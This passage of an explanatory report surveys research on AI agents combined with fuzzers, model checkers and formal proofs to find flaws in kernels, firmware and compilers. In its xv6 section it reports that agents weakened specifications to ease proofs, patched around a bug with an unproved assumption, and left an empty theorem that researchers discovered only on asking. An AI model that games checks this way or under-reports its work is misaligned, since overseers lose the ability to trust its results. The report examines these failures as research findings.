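To find out how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same challenges. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams' systems together found 22 of the remaining 29, many of which required inputs in a complicated format or with a particular mathematical property. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to the models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges that specified which code had recently changed, a strong hint about where to look.

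The ranking is weaker evidence of how best to combine the two tools. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, mostly because its system kept running while others broke down.

### What each half contributes

| Test | Fuzzer alone | Model without a fuzzer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 100 known Linux flaws | 25 | – | 73 |
| Li and colleagues, a sample of 60 known Linux flaws | – | 39 | 47 |
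| Wu and colleagues, 100 suspected Linux flaws | 9 | 49 | – |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 63 planted flaws in applications | 34 | – | 54 |

No row compares all three approaches, but adding a model to a fuzzer helped much more than adding a fuzzer to a model. These tests suit models because each kernel test supplied a fix or a written warning that the model could interpret, and many of the challenge's tasks pointed to recent changes. In a search for unknown flaws, the agent has to choose its own targets, so the fuzzer's broad coverage may matter more.

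The fuzzer probably also helps reproduce known flaws, though less. In five runs on the sample of 60, SyzHarness reproduced between 47 and 52 flaws, compared with 39 for the model alone.

Pairing an agent with a fuzzer helps most clearly with race conditions. SyzHarness reproduced 19 of 24 races, whereas K-REPRO, an agent without a fuzzer, had reproduced only 7 of 24 in a very similar set of kernelCTF flaws. A fuzzer runs slightly different versions of the same program thousands of times, so the operations are likely to eventually overlap in the way needed to trigger the race. SyzHarness also used a newer model, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because with K-REPRO's model it still reproduced 70 of the 100 flaws, compared with K-REPRO's 56. SyzHarness was slower, with successful runs taking an average of 2.9 hours, compared with 12 minutes for K-REPRO.

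In 14 of 20 SyzHarness failures, the fuzzer reached the right file or function but did not trigger the flaw, because the model's steps had not created the necessary conditions.

A failing run is strong evidence that some flaw exists, but it may not be the suspected one. In Wu and colleagues' test, SyzDirect caused 27 crashes, only 9 of which matched the warning. Li and colleagues guarded against this by checking that each crash disappeared once the fix was in place, which ruled out 2 of SyzHarness's 80 apparent successes. A new flaw has no fix to check against, so someone has to compare the crash with the suspected cause.

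### Flaws that cause no crash

The kernel tests provide little evidence about flaws that don't crash the machine. ReproCue counted a success only when the kernel reported a fault, and 98% of the kernelCTF flaws in the SyzHarness test were memory errors. Neither test would normally detect a missing permission check. Theori's scanner found Copy Fail, a logic error, by examining the code.

A fuzzer can catch flaws that don't crash the program if someone gives it a rule to check. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge included path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the permitted folder. A detector can report access to off-limits files as a failure.

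Kernels have many rules that nobody has written in a form a machine could check, such as which code must release an object. A model could propose rules from the code and its documentation. But a failing run would show only that the kernel had broken a proposed rule, and a maintainer would still have to decide whether the rule was right.

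## Agents paired with specifications, model checkers and proofs

A specification gives a tool the rules it needs to recognise flaws that cause no crash. It also lets the tool reason about all inputs at once instead of running the code on one input at a time. Hardly any kernel code has a specification, so several research systems from 2026 use language models to write one.

### Hoare triples

A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds after C finishes. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For a function, they form a contract in which callers must ensure that P holds and can then rely on Q.

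A hypothetical function copies n bytes into a 112-byte buffer. Its precondition is that n is at most 112. Its postcondition is that the first n bytes of the buffer match the source and that no other memory has changed. A reader can check the function against these conditions without reading any other code.

Now suppose a caller guarantees only that n is at most 1,024. This guarantee does not imply the precondition. When n = 113, for example, the guarantee holds, but the copy writes one byte past the end of the buffer. Both functions can look correct on their own because the mistake is in how they fit together.

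A counterexample can be a false alarm. If code elsewhere in the program never passes this caller a length above 100, n = 113 cannot occur, and the caller's guarantee was looser than necessary. Much of the work in the systems below goes into telling real flaws from false alarms.

Contracts make large programs manageable to verify because proofs about the parts combine. If {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q} both hold, then so does {P} F₁; F₂ {Q}, where F₁; F₂ means running F₁ and then F₂. A tool can therefore check thousands of functions separately if each has a contract.

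### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker considers every input, but follows the program for only a limited number of steps. It turns the code and its specification into a logical formula that an input satisfies exactly when it causes a violation within that limit. A solver then searches for such an input. If it finds one, that input is a concrete counterexample, such as n = 113. If it proves that none exists, the code meets its specification within the limit.

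Suppose the invented function copies one byte on each pass through a loop, so the first bad write happens on pass 113. Even if n can be as high as 1,024, a checker with a bound of 100 passes misses the overflow, and it needs a bound of at least 113 to find it. Some checkers can also show that no execution goes beyond the bound, in which case a clean result covers every execution. But raising the bound makes the formula larger, and for long loops the solver may run out of time or memory.

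### FM-Agent

In *FM-AGENT*, released in April 2026, Ding, Wang and Chen had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a contract in ordinary English for every function in four large programs. Conventional checkers can't process English, so the model also does the reasoning.

FM-Agent works from the top down, starting with the program's entry points. It derives each further function's contract partly from its callers, inferring the precondition from the values they pass and the postcondition from how they use the result. A contract derived from faulty code alone tends to describe the fault as intended. In one of the programs, a C compiler, a function wrongly rejected some of the language's keywords. A contract that the model derived from the function alone listed the rejections as correct, while one derived from the callers did not.

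The model then goes through each function block by block, writing down the conditions that must hold after each block. If the final conditions don't imply the postcondition, FM-Agent treats this as a possible bug and makes up to ten attempts to write a test that triggers it in the whole program. It reports only the bugs that a test confirms.

To show that a model can reason this way, Ding and colleagues asked Claude to predict the results of small functions on random inputs. It was right in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). This only partly supports the claim, because a contract has to hold for all permitted inputs and each prediction concerned only one. At that accuracy, a chain of 50 steps would be free of errors only about half the time if the errors were independent. Running the tests can remove the resulting false alarms, but it can't find a bug in a function that the model wrongly passed.

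FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in 277,000 lines of code in about two days. Of these, 339 were in the compiler, 141 in a deep learning framework, 23 in a small operating system kernel and 19 in a database engine. On the compiler, Ding and colleagues also tested a simpler version that drew contracts only from each function's own code and asked the model directly whether the code met them. It found 57 bugs, about a sixth as many. The simpler version dropped both the top-down contracts and the step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

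Coding agents had written all four programs. Their developers had tested three of them in several ways, but none had been through the years of use, fuzzing and review that Linux has. So FM-Agent's rate of almost two bugs per thousand lines doesn't indicate how many it would find in mature code. FM-Agent also can't reason about concurrent code, so it can't find race conditions or analyze much of a modern kernel.

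Most of the 522 are not known to be vulnerabilities either. Of the 23 in the operating system kernel, four corrupted memory or overflowed the stack. Others were ordinary mistakes, such as a network test that always failed if its time limit was very short.

### BMC-Agent

In FM-Agent, a model both writes the contract and judges whether the code meets it. BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues describe in *Agentic Model Checking*, leaves the judging to a bounded model checker. The system first appeared in May 2026 and uses Claude Sonnet to propose a formal contract for each function, choose the properties and bounds to check, and select which called functions the checker should examine in full. For the other called functions, the checker uses their contracts instead of their code.

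A counterexample for one function may be impossible in the program as a whole, so BMC-Agent puts each one through four tests. First, it restores the real code of the called functions, then uses a solver to check whether the callers could supply the input. Next, an agent writes a program that tries to reproduce the failure from a higher entry point. Finally, it uses a model to judge whether the situation could arise on a real system.

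When a counterexample fails these tests, an agent can tighten the contract to exclude it, but this risks hiding a real flaw. In the invented example, requiring n to be at most 112 removes the counterexample n = 113 from the copying function even if its callers break the new rule. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a new precondition only if the solver finds no known caller that violates it. The caller that allows 1,024 bytes would fail this check, so the flaw would stay visible. The check is less effective for a function that outside programs can call directly, because BMC-Agent can't examine unknown callers.

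Sun and colleagues compared BMC-Agent with established checkers on 29 tasks from old Linux drivers, each containing a known error. The checker CBMC found 10 errors on its own and 18 when directed by BMC-Agent. CPAchecker found 13 and ESBMC found 10. On 27 smaller tasks from an Amazon code library, CBMC caught all seven errors without a false alarm, both with and without the agents. The agents seem to help mainly when the code is too large for the checker to analyze all at once. However, the driver test, where the agents did help, could not measure false alarms because every task contained an error.

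They also ran both BMC-Agent and FM-Agent on VibeOS, the AI-written operating system from Ding and colleagues' study, and checked the reports by hand.

| System | Suspected bugs | Confirmed | Precision | Functions with a confirmed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Agent | 120 | 20 | 17% | 20 |
| BMC-Agent | 43 | 21 | 49% | 13 |

The gap in precision probably overstates BMC-Agent's advantage. Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent and judged the results of both systems, and they note that the released version of FM-Agent had no equivalent to BMC-Agent's replay of failures. The two systems also count bugs differently, because BMC-Agent can report several in one function.

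Neither list of faulty functions is close to complete. FM-Agent found 20 and BMC-Agent found 13, but only four appear on both lists. Estimating the total from this overlap gives about 65 faulty functions (20 × 13 ÷ 4). This is probably too high, because the systems are good at finding different kinds of bug, which makes the overlap small. BMC-Agent found mostly arithmetic and memory errors. FM-Agent also found six functions that broke their documented behaviour, for instance by reporting success after a partial failure, and BMC-Agent found none of that kind.

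The VibeOS run cost an estimated $90, or about $4 per confirmed bug. That excludes the time people spent sorting the real bugs from the 22 false positives.

BMC-Agent still depends heavily on the model's judgement. The checker can establish that a counterexample exists, but a person or a model must first choose suitable checks and bounds. On a subset of functions with 11 confirmed bugs, BMC-Agent found only two when Sun and colleagues replaced the agent's choice of checks and bounds with fixed settings. It found one without the model's final assessment of whether a failure was realistic, which also guides the repair of contracts, and seven without the replay.

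The best outside confirmation of BMC-Agent's findings comes from Linux, where maintainers had by 23 November 2026 merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed. All 14 concern drivers that mishandled errors or failed to clean up properly, for example by switching off a device's clock after an attempt to suspend the device had failed. These are real bugs in widely used code, but Sun and colleagues do not present them as vulnerabilities. The team also confirmed 68 defects in 11 other projects in its own review, 32 of them in the bootloader U-Boot. It does not say how many false alarms it discarded to reach either total.

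### EVIDENT

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that sorts warnings raised by static analysers about kernel drivers. It is designed to dismiss warnings, which requires ruling out every execution that could cause the error, whereas a single execution is enough to show that a bug is real.

EVIDENT relies on Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyser, meaning that any error it rules out can't happen in the code it examined. To guarantee this, it tracks ranges of possible values that may be wider than the real ones, so it also raises false alarms. Running it precisely on a driver and all the surrounding kernel code would take too long, so EVIDENT has a model write a harness, a small program that sets up just enough of the kernel to examine the suspicious operation.

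The verdict applies to the harness, so it can be wrong about the real driver. If the model writes a harness that limits lengths to 100, the analyser will correctly report that copying into a 112-byte buffer is safe, even if the real driver accepts 113. EVIDENT guards against this by making numeric inputs cover every value their type allows. It then checks whether the set-up code has narrowed those values, whether the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and whether the analysis skips part of the path described in the warning. If a harness fails a check and the model can't repair it, the warning stays on the list.

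Li, Zhou and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier system for filtering warnings, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In both, the model makes the final decision. The results below are for GPT-5.5, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Method | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Share of remaining warnings that are real |
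|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |

In all four lists, roughly four in ten warnings are real bugs. But the lists from BugLens and Codex are shorter partly because they omit between 28% and 45% of the real bugs. BugLens has higher accuracy than EVIDENT (76.5% to 71%), but accuracy is a poor measure here because it treats an unnecessary review and a missed bug as equally bad.

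EVIDENT also kept all 40 real bugs when run with three other models, and dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms. The weaker models mostly failed by leaving warnings unresolved, which gives reviewers more to check but doesn't hide real bugs.

In one variation, GPT-5.5 chose the input values itself, with no checks on the harness, and the system dismissed nine real bugs. Most were missed because GPT-5.5 chose ranges that were plausible in normal use but that an attacker could go outside. In another variation, GPT-5.5 had EVIDENT's own harnesses and analysis results but made the final decision. It dismissed four real bugs, and slightly fewer false alarms than the analyser alone. For three of the four bugs, it had misunderstood how C handles integers.

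Both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had missed one of the 40 real bugs, an out-of-bounds write in an audio driver. The check next to the write does not cover every value that the data type allows, although it looks sufficient. The vendor had patched the bug separately.

Losing none of 40 bugs is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 40 bugs came from one detector and two groups of drivers. The team had debugged its three checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although it used a different model to do so and finalised the checks before the evaluation. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harness could pass all three checks and still omit the behaviour that causes a bug.

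### Where the verdict comes from

| System | What the model supplies | What settles the result | How the model can hide a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Agent | Contracts in English and the reasoning about each function | A running test, but only for functions that the model suspects | By passing a faulty function |
| BMC-Agent | Formal contracts, bounds and a final assessment | A bounded model checker, followed by checks on the callers, a replay and the model's assessment | By setting too low a bound or rejecting a real counterexample |
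| EVIDENT | A harness | A sound analyser, if the harness passes three checks | By leaving out inputs or code |

A running test is the most convincing way to confirm a flaw, though it can mislead if it puts the program into a state the real system never reaches. EVIDENT's results suggest that a sound checker is better than a model's judgement for dismissing a suspected flaw, even though it keeps more false alarms.

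An agent could search widely for vulnerabilities, a running test could confirm what it finds, and a sound checker could rule out suspected vulnerabilities that are impossible. The agent's assumptions would still need separate checks. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a similar prototype, in which a coding agent prepares real C code for verification and independent guards check its work for soundness and precision.

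### Models of hypervisors and processors

Hypervisors are promising targets for this approach because they can be small and their purpose, keeping guests apart, is fairly easy to state. In Android, for example, the Linux kernel gives control of the processor's hypervisor level to a hypervisor called pKVM during boot, as *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)* (2022) explains. Linux then runs as a guest with fewer privileges, and pKVM protects the other guests from it.

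The same paper examines how pKVM manages memory on Arm processors, where one part of the chip may briefly keep using an address mapping after another part has changed it. The researchers read the code by hand and reduced its main memory operations to 14 small tests to compare with a formal model of the processor. They did this before agents could do much of the work, and nobody appears to have published a study that pairs agents with pKVM's formal models.

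A specification can be used as a test oracle, a program that checks whether the specification allows what a system did. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) recommends this as a low-effort first step towards proof and cites an existing specification of this kind for pKVM. With such an oracle, an agent or fuzzer could detect that a hypervisor had given a guest the wrong page of memory even if nothing crashed. Nobody would have to work out the right answer for each test by hand.

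Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod stress that a proof about a whole hypervisor needs much more, including accurate models of the processor, the programming language, the compiler's internal language and how the final program is put together. Research groups have spent years building some of these models, and combining them is still an open problem.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Their proof covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. To describe the hardware, they combined the official formal model of the RISC-V processor with their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

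The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, and took 102 days. The project found 13 bugs. Ten were in the kernel, including several that could crash it. One was in a user program. Another was in the processor model, where one processor core could restore a memory mapping that another had removed. The last was in a tool that translates the processor model into a different proof language.

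People still did the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at writing proofs once the specifications were clear, but poor at inventing useful abstractions and at organising the reasoning about concurrency. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Several times, an agent spent days adding definitions without making progress, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal.

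### When the specification is wrong

All these methods compare code with a specification, so an error in the specification can hide a real flaw or cause a false report. In the copying example, if the postcondition covers only the first n bytes of the copy and not the memory after the buffer, a checker using that postcondition alone could accept the overflow. A precondition that n be at most 64 would instead make a harmless call with n = 100 look like a mistake.

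Deriving contracts from callers reduces the first problem but can't remove it, since every caller may rely on the same wrong assumption. Models are also unreliable at writing formal specifications. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, reports that models and agents fail to produce correct ones even under best-effort conditions.

OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, takes the small test programs that open-source projects already use for fuzzing and has a Claude agent prove that they never crash. Anthropic and Theorem applied it to 239 of these programs from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, including some that a fuzzer would be unlikely to reach. An independent program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent. However, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-QED* that a valid proof gives no protection if it proves the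 wrong thing.

A fuzzing program usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. Lim and colleagues built a small library with a memory error that appears only when a program makes a second, legal call to the same function. A fuzzing program that calls the function once is safe for every input, so a proof of its safety would be correct even though the library is vulnerable. Their example is invented, so it doesn't show how often OSS-Verify misses such flaws.

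They propose replacing these programs with ones that cover every legal sequence of calls, and have released examples for 29 libraries. An agent writes the new programs from the library's code and documentation, so it may again have misunderstood the rules. The new programs are also harder to prove, because the proof has to cover sequences of any length.

An agent trying to finish a proof may also weaken the specification. Early in the xv6 project, agents often changed what a function was supposed to do to make the proof easier. One agent worked around a bug without noticing it, by altering the kernel's code and adding an unproved assumption. For a time, a theorem about surviving power failures was empty because it assumed a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this in a long project document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete.

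Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main defence is to prove one theorem about what a user can see, such as exactly what the system may print after someone types a command. The thousands of intermediate specifications only have to be good enough to support that theorem, and the proof checker rejects the whole proof if they don't fit together. People can then concentrate on reading the theorem and the model of the hardware. This suits a small system with a simple visible purpose, but for a kernel as varied as Linux, even the theorem would be very long.

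### Finding a flaw and proving that none is left

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod see no reason to believe that automated bug-finding will catch every flaw. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but only within limits that vary by project.

Sun and colleagues report clean results from BMC-Agent for functions in mature libraries, including some that decode data in the encryption library OpenSSL. A clean result means that the checker found no violation of the selected properties, within the chosen bound, under a contract that a model helped to write. This is stronger evidence than a model's assurance that the code looks safe, but a flaw could still lie outside the properties, the bound or the contract.

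OSS-Verify's proofs cover all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, but only for single-threaded programs. The xv6 theorem covers several processor cores and every interleaving of their actions. It restricts what the system may do but doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond. It also doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets, which for many users is the main thing a kernel should prevent.

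Flaws can also occur in the software that a verified program relies on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof did not cover that runtime.

Even so, proofs now take much less work. Lim and colleagues report that verifying seL4, a small kernel, by hand took about twenty person-years. The xv6 project took two researchers and their agents 102 days, although the kernels and theorems differ too much for an exact comparison. Mainstream kernels are much harder to verify. The research company Galois plans to verify the Linux kernel's code for WireGuard, which encrypts network connections, and its *High Voltage* sets the goal of reducing person-years of work to days or weeks.

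## Studies of firmware

An agent can test a suspected kernel flaw in a virtual machine and start a fresh one if the kernel crashes. Testing firmware is rarely this easy, because most of it runs only on a particular device and most manufacturers do not publish the source code. The best documented results so far come from projects without these obstacles.

### What makes firmware a separate case

Without source code, an agent has to work from the device's machine code, usually after a decompiler has turned it into something like C. The result lacks much of what helps a reader, such as names and comments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs as Firmware Experts* that models do poorly on large firmware for this reason, and because its many different components depend on one another. Their system, FirmHive, spreads the work over a growing tree of agents. It inspected about 2.3 times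 as many files as earlier agents and raised about 5.6 times as many alerts, though more alerts need not mean more real flaws.

Firmware also depends on responses from its hardware. To run it on an ordinary computer, which engineers call rehosting, testers have to imitate the device. With a poor imitation, the firmware may crash where it would not on the device, or never reach code that the device runs all the time. *Fuzzing techniques for automated vulnerability detection in IoT firmware* (Feng, 2026) describes testing microcontroller firmware as slow and inaccurate because the software is so closely tied to special hardware. Agents may be able to help imitate the device, which is the aim of *FirmPilot* (2026).

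An agent can misjudge a device if it relies on code alone. When Bajaj and colleagues used agents on the firmware of small devices, one agent reported a flaw in Bluetooth encryption because it had found blank keys. The agent recognised its mistake from the device's behaviour, but only after a person pressed it to check.

Feng says that patching devices in the field is often difficult, expensive or impossible. Nobody can change firmware built into the chip. Finding a flaw before release therefore matters more for firmware than for a kernel, and publishing one after release can help attackers for as long as the device stays in use.

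### Mjolnir and roots of trust

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, November 2026) uses agents to look for vulnerabilities in three open-source roots of trust. Caliptra is built into data-centre chips, OpenTitan is a separate security chip found in Chromebooks, and OpenPRoT is firmware that checks a server's other components before they start. The paper covers six targets with about 72,000 lines of code. Five are firmware, and the sixth is part of OpenTitan's hardware design, the code that describes the chip's circuits.

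Flaws in a root of trust often cause no crash. An early prototype of Mjolnir found that Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to issue them (CVE-2026-7328). An agent can recognise such a mistake only if it knows which senders the project trusts. Some correct code also looks wrong, such as OpenTitan's, which deliberately checks certain values twice because an attacker with physical access might make the chip skip one check. An agent unaware of this may report the second check as redundant, or fail to notice where a second check is missing.

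Mjolnir's agents receive a threat model of at most 90 lines that lists what the project must protect, where its trust boundaries lie and which attacks matter most. Another agent uses the documentation and code to write them a summary of the project's design, including its deliberate oddities. One agent then examines each file, another merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer rejects findings that the code doesn't support.

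For each finding that survives, an agent tries to write a test in the project's own test system. Depending on the target, the test runs on a software model of the hardware, with stand-ins for missing components, or in a simulation of the circuit. The test counts only if it triggers the flaw in unaltered production code, since an agent could otherwise "prove" a flaw by removing the check that prevents it. If the test doesn't trigger the flaw, the finding normally stays open as unverified, because some flaws appear only on real hardware.

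MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir three times with each of three models on Caliptra's runtime firmware, the part that handles commands after start-up. They also ran single agents with a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities. The single agents in this table, like Mjolnir, had the threat model. Caliptra's maintainers judged the findings without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Findings per run | Judged real | Cost per run |
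|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | $180 |
| Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 sampled | $31 |
| Mjolnir, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | $8 |
| Single agent with the whole directory, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | 11 of 14 | $3.50 |
| Single agent for each file, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33 | 9 of 12 sampled | $4.60 |

Mjolnir had the best precision, but its perfect score seems to come partly from discarding real bugs. If three quarters of the 33 findings in the last row were real, the simple approach delivered about 25 real findings per run for less than $5, three times as many as Mjolnir with the same model. Some were probably repeats, since nothing merged duplicates, and a sample of 12 is small.

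For a second test, MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security bugs in Caliptra's core firmware that developers had fixed after the training data of both Gemini models ended. With Flash, Mjolnir's agents noticed 18 of them, but its reviewer dismissed 8, leaving 10. With the stronger Argon model, the agents noticed 19 and 17 survived review. The best single agents found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. Mjolnir's lead is modest given that each system ran only once and results vary a lot between runs. In five Flash runs on the runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one run.

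Argon's 17 bugs included all five that had CVE numbers. Most of the ordinary security bugs that Mjolnir missed with both models depended on an external standard or on how the hardware behaves across a reset. An agent can't easily learn either from the code.

The maintainers also disagreed about what counts as a security bug. When more than one judged the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, no better than chance. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself, while another was more willing to count a missing protection as a security bug. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and accepted the finding in 20 of them. Those 20 included six of Flash's 24 successes. Counting all six as false alarms would lower Flash's precision to 75%, though the same strictness would probably lower the single agents' scores too.

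On the other five targets, maintainers accepted 27 of 29 findings, including all five in the hardware design. One of the two false alarms occurred because the test used a stand-in for the hardware that allowed an access the real hardware blocks. Maintainers confirmed three findings that tests had failed to reproduce.

In total, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, but the 37 from Caliptra's runtime firmware include repeats from different runs. Based on the paper's count of distinct locations, the total without repeats is probably between 43 and 54. In some of these, a protection is missing, but an attacker could exploit the gap only with something else, such as physical access to the chip.

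The developers' response was unusually favourable. Three root-of-trust projects now run Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code, and it checked more than 800 changes in four months. But Lundin is affiliated with Caliptra, so these were not unsolicited reports from strangers. The paper withholds details of the new bugs while developers prepare fixes.

### Routers and other connected devices

In *FirmAgent*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fuzzer and two agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 to test 14 firmware images from seven manufacturers without source code. Most of the images were for home routers.

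FirmAgent uses a fuzzer to find starting points for a model, whereas in most such pairings the model helps the fuzzer. In a pilot on six firmware images, the fuzzer reached about 90% of the places where outside input enters the program, but only about 25% of the risky operations that this input might affect, because checks in the program stopped it. An agent can read the code beyond those checks. FirmAgent fuzzes each image for an hour to locate the entry points, and one agent then follows the input from there through the decompiled code. A second agent completes the fuzzer's input to make a proof of vulnerability.

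FirmAgent raised 200 alerts, of which 182 were real vulnerabilities, a precision of 91%. Of these, 140 were new, and 17 had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. On real devices, 167 of the 182 proofs of concept worked unchanged, and the other 15 needed small corrections by hand. In all 18 false alarms, the model reported a buffer overflow because it had misjudged the sizes involved. Among the older tools in the comparison, HermeScan found the most vulnerabilities, 71. When Ji and colleagues kept FirmAgent's entry points but replaced the agent's tracing with HermeScan's, the total was again 71, so the agent accounts for most of the improvement.

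These figures apply only to firmware that can run outside its device, because Ji and colleagues chose only such images. They acknowledge that rehosting often fails, especially with newer firmware, and that their set-up can run only one service at a time. The sample includes Linksys's WRT54G, a router line from the early 2000s. Newly found flaws in such products are real but are weak evidence about current devices. *PANGOLIN*, which also combines a fuzzer with an agent, is for devices whose web services use several programming languages.

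### Phones tested over the air

*5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026) used real phones rather than imitations to test the firmware of the modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. In an isolated laboratory, an agent sent altered network messages to a phone by radio, checked the phone's logs for a modem crash and decided what to try next. The firmware is proprietary, so the agent had no code to read.

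Across five phones with MediaTek or UNISOC modems, the agent caused an average of 21 crashes per run, 4.5 of them distinct. Runs averaged less than two hours on every phone. 5Ghoul, a conventional fuzzer for the same task, averaged 1.2 crashes in two and a half hours. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that cost about $4 per run, was the best of six models.

The agent was much less successful at finding new flaws. The vendors confirmed the 46 distinct crashes but had already received reports of 44 of them. The other two, both in MediaTek modems, were high-severity flaws that an attacker could use to disable the modem, and one is listed as CVE-2026-20525. Hua and colleagues call a crash "novel" if they found no public account of it, but the vendors already knew about most of these crashes. Two of the phones had security updates from 2020 and 2023, so later versions may have fixed some of the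 flaws.

Published work helped the agent too. When Hua and colleagues blocked its access to research papers and the main websites with published exploits, only one run in five caused a crash. They then studied the successful run and told the agent to search more broadly. With access still blocked, it averaged 17 crashes on one phone and 22 on the other.

Tests on real hardware showed reliably that a crash had occurred but gave little evidence of its cause. A phone's log might include only the file and line where the modem stopped. Hua and colleagues could not tell whether a given crash came from a memory error, which might give an attacker control, or from a safety check working as intended. They could recommend stricter checks on incoming values but could not write or test a fix.

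### Boot loaders, start-up firmware and server controllers

Boot loaders, the programs that load an operating system, are easier to study because several widely used ones are open source. In March 2025, Microsoft reported 20 vulnerabilities in three of them. Eleven were in GRUB2, which starts most Linux computers, and the rest were in two boot loaders common in embedded devices, U-Boot (4) and Barebox (5). The team used a static analyser, a fuzzer, manual review and Security Copilot, an AI assistant that people directed step by step.

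When Microsoft's team asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in GRUB2's code for one file system, three were false alarms, one was not exploitable and one was a real integer overflow. Copilot was more useful for finding the same mistake elsewhere in GRUB2 and identifying other projects that shared GRUB2's code, which led the team to U-Boot and Barebox. Microsoft estimates that Copilot saved about a week of work, but does not say which of the 20 flaws the team would have missed without it.

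Maintainers of all three boot loaders released fixes in February 2025, before the report appeared. The flaws in GRUB2 could let an attacker bypass Secure Boot, which makes a computer's firmware accept only approved boot loaders. Releasing a fixed version does not remove this risk by itself, because an attacker may be able to install an old, vulnerable version until the computer is updated to reject it. Microsoft warns that such updates involve several manufacturers and can leave a device unusable, which is a good reason to roll them out slowly.

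There is less public evidence about agents finding vulnerabilities in the start-up firmware of PCs and servers, which mostly follows a standard called UEFI. Machiry and Glosner (2025) wrote in *FuzzUEr* that no techniques existed for detecting vulnerabilities in UEFI's interfaces, and they built a conventional fuzzer to do so. Binarly's *Can AI Hack Firmware?* (2026) tests language models on UEFI firmware.

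Management controllers are small computers inside servers that let administrators operate the servers remotely. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, presented in 2026, describes flaws that let attackers bypass security controls in eight controller implementations, including those of Dell, HPE and Supermicro. In June 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credited Hoang Bui and the red team of the cloud company CoreWeave with finding a command-injection flaw in Supermicro's controllers. It is unclear whether AI helped in either case.

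### Why there is less evidence than for kernels

Mjolnir's six targets together contain less than 3% as much code as OpenAI's agents analysed in Linux in October 2026. Firmware is harder to test, which probably explains more of this gap than weaker agents do. With source code and a model of the hardware, Mjolnir found half of Caliptra's known bugs. Even DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, did well on router firmware that could run on an ordinary computer. Agents do seem weak at anticipating how hardware behaves, but better models alone won't provide researchers with a working copy of a device to test.

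Vendors also do not disclose everything that people have found. The 44 modem crashes that other researchers had already reported show that a vendor may know about many flaws before the public does. Manufacturers have the source code and the devices, so they are in the best position to use agents. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that a system of more than 100 agents helped the company's researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical. A modem or router manufacturer could run a similar search without disclosing it.

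## Studies of compilers

Compilers are much easier to test than firmware. GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used, are open source and run on any ordinary computer, so a fuzzer can try thousands of test programs an hour. It is harder to tell whether the compiler translated a program correctly and, if it didn't, whether the error puts anyone at risk.

### Stages and failures

A compiler usually works in three stages. The front end reads the source code, checks it against the rules of the language and translates it into an intermediate form. The middle end applies a series of optimisations to this form to make the program faster or smaller. The back end produces machine instructions for a particular processor. Compilers for different languages can share the middle and back ends. The Rust compiler, for example, relies on LLVM for most optimisations and for the machine code, so bugs in LLVM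 can affect Rust programs.

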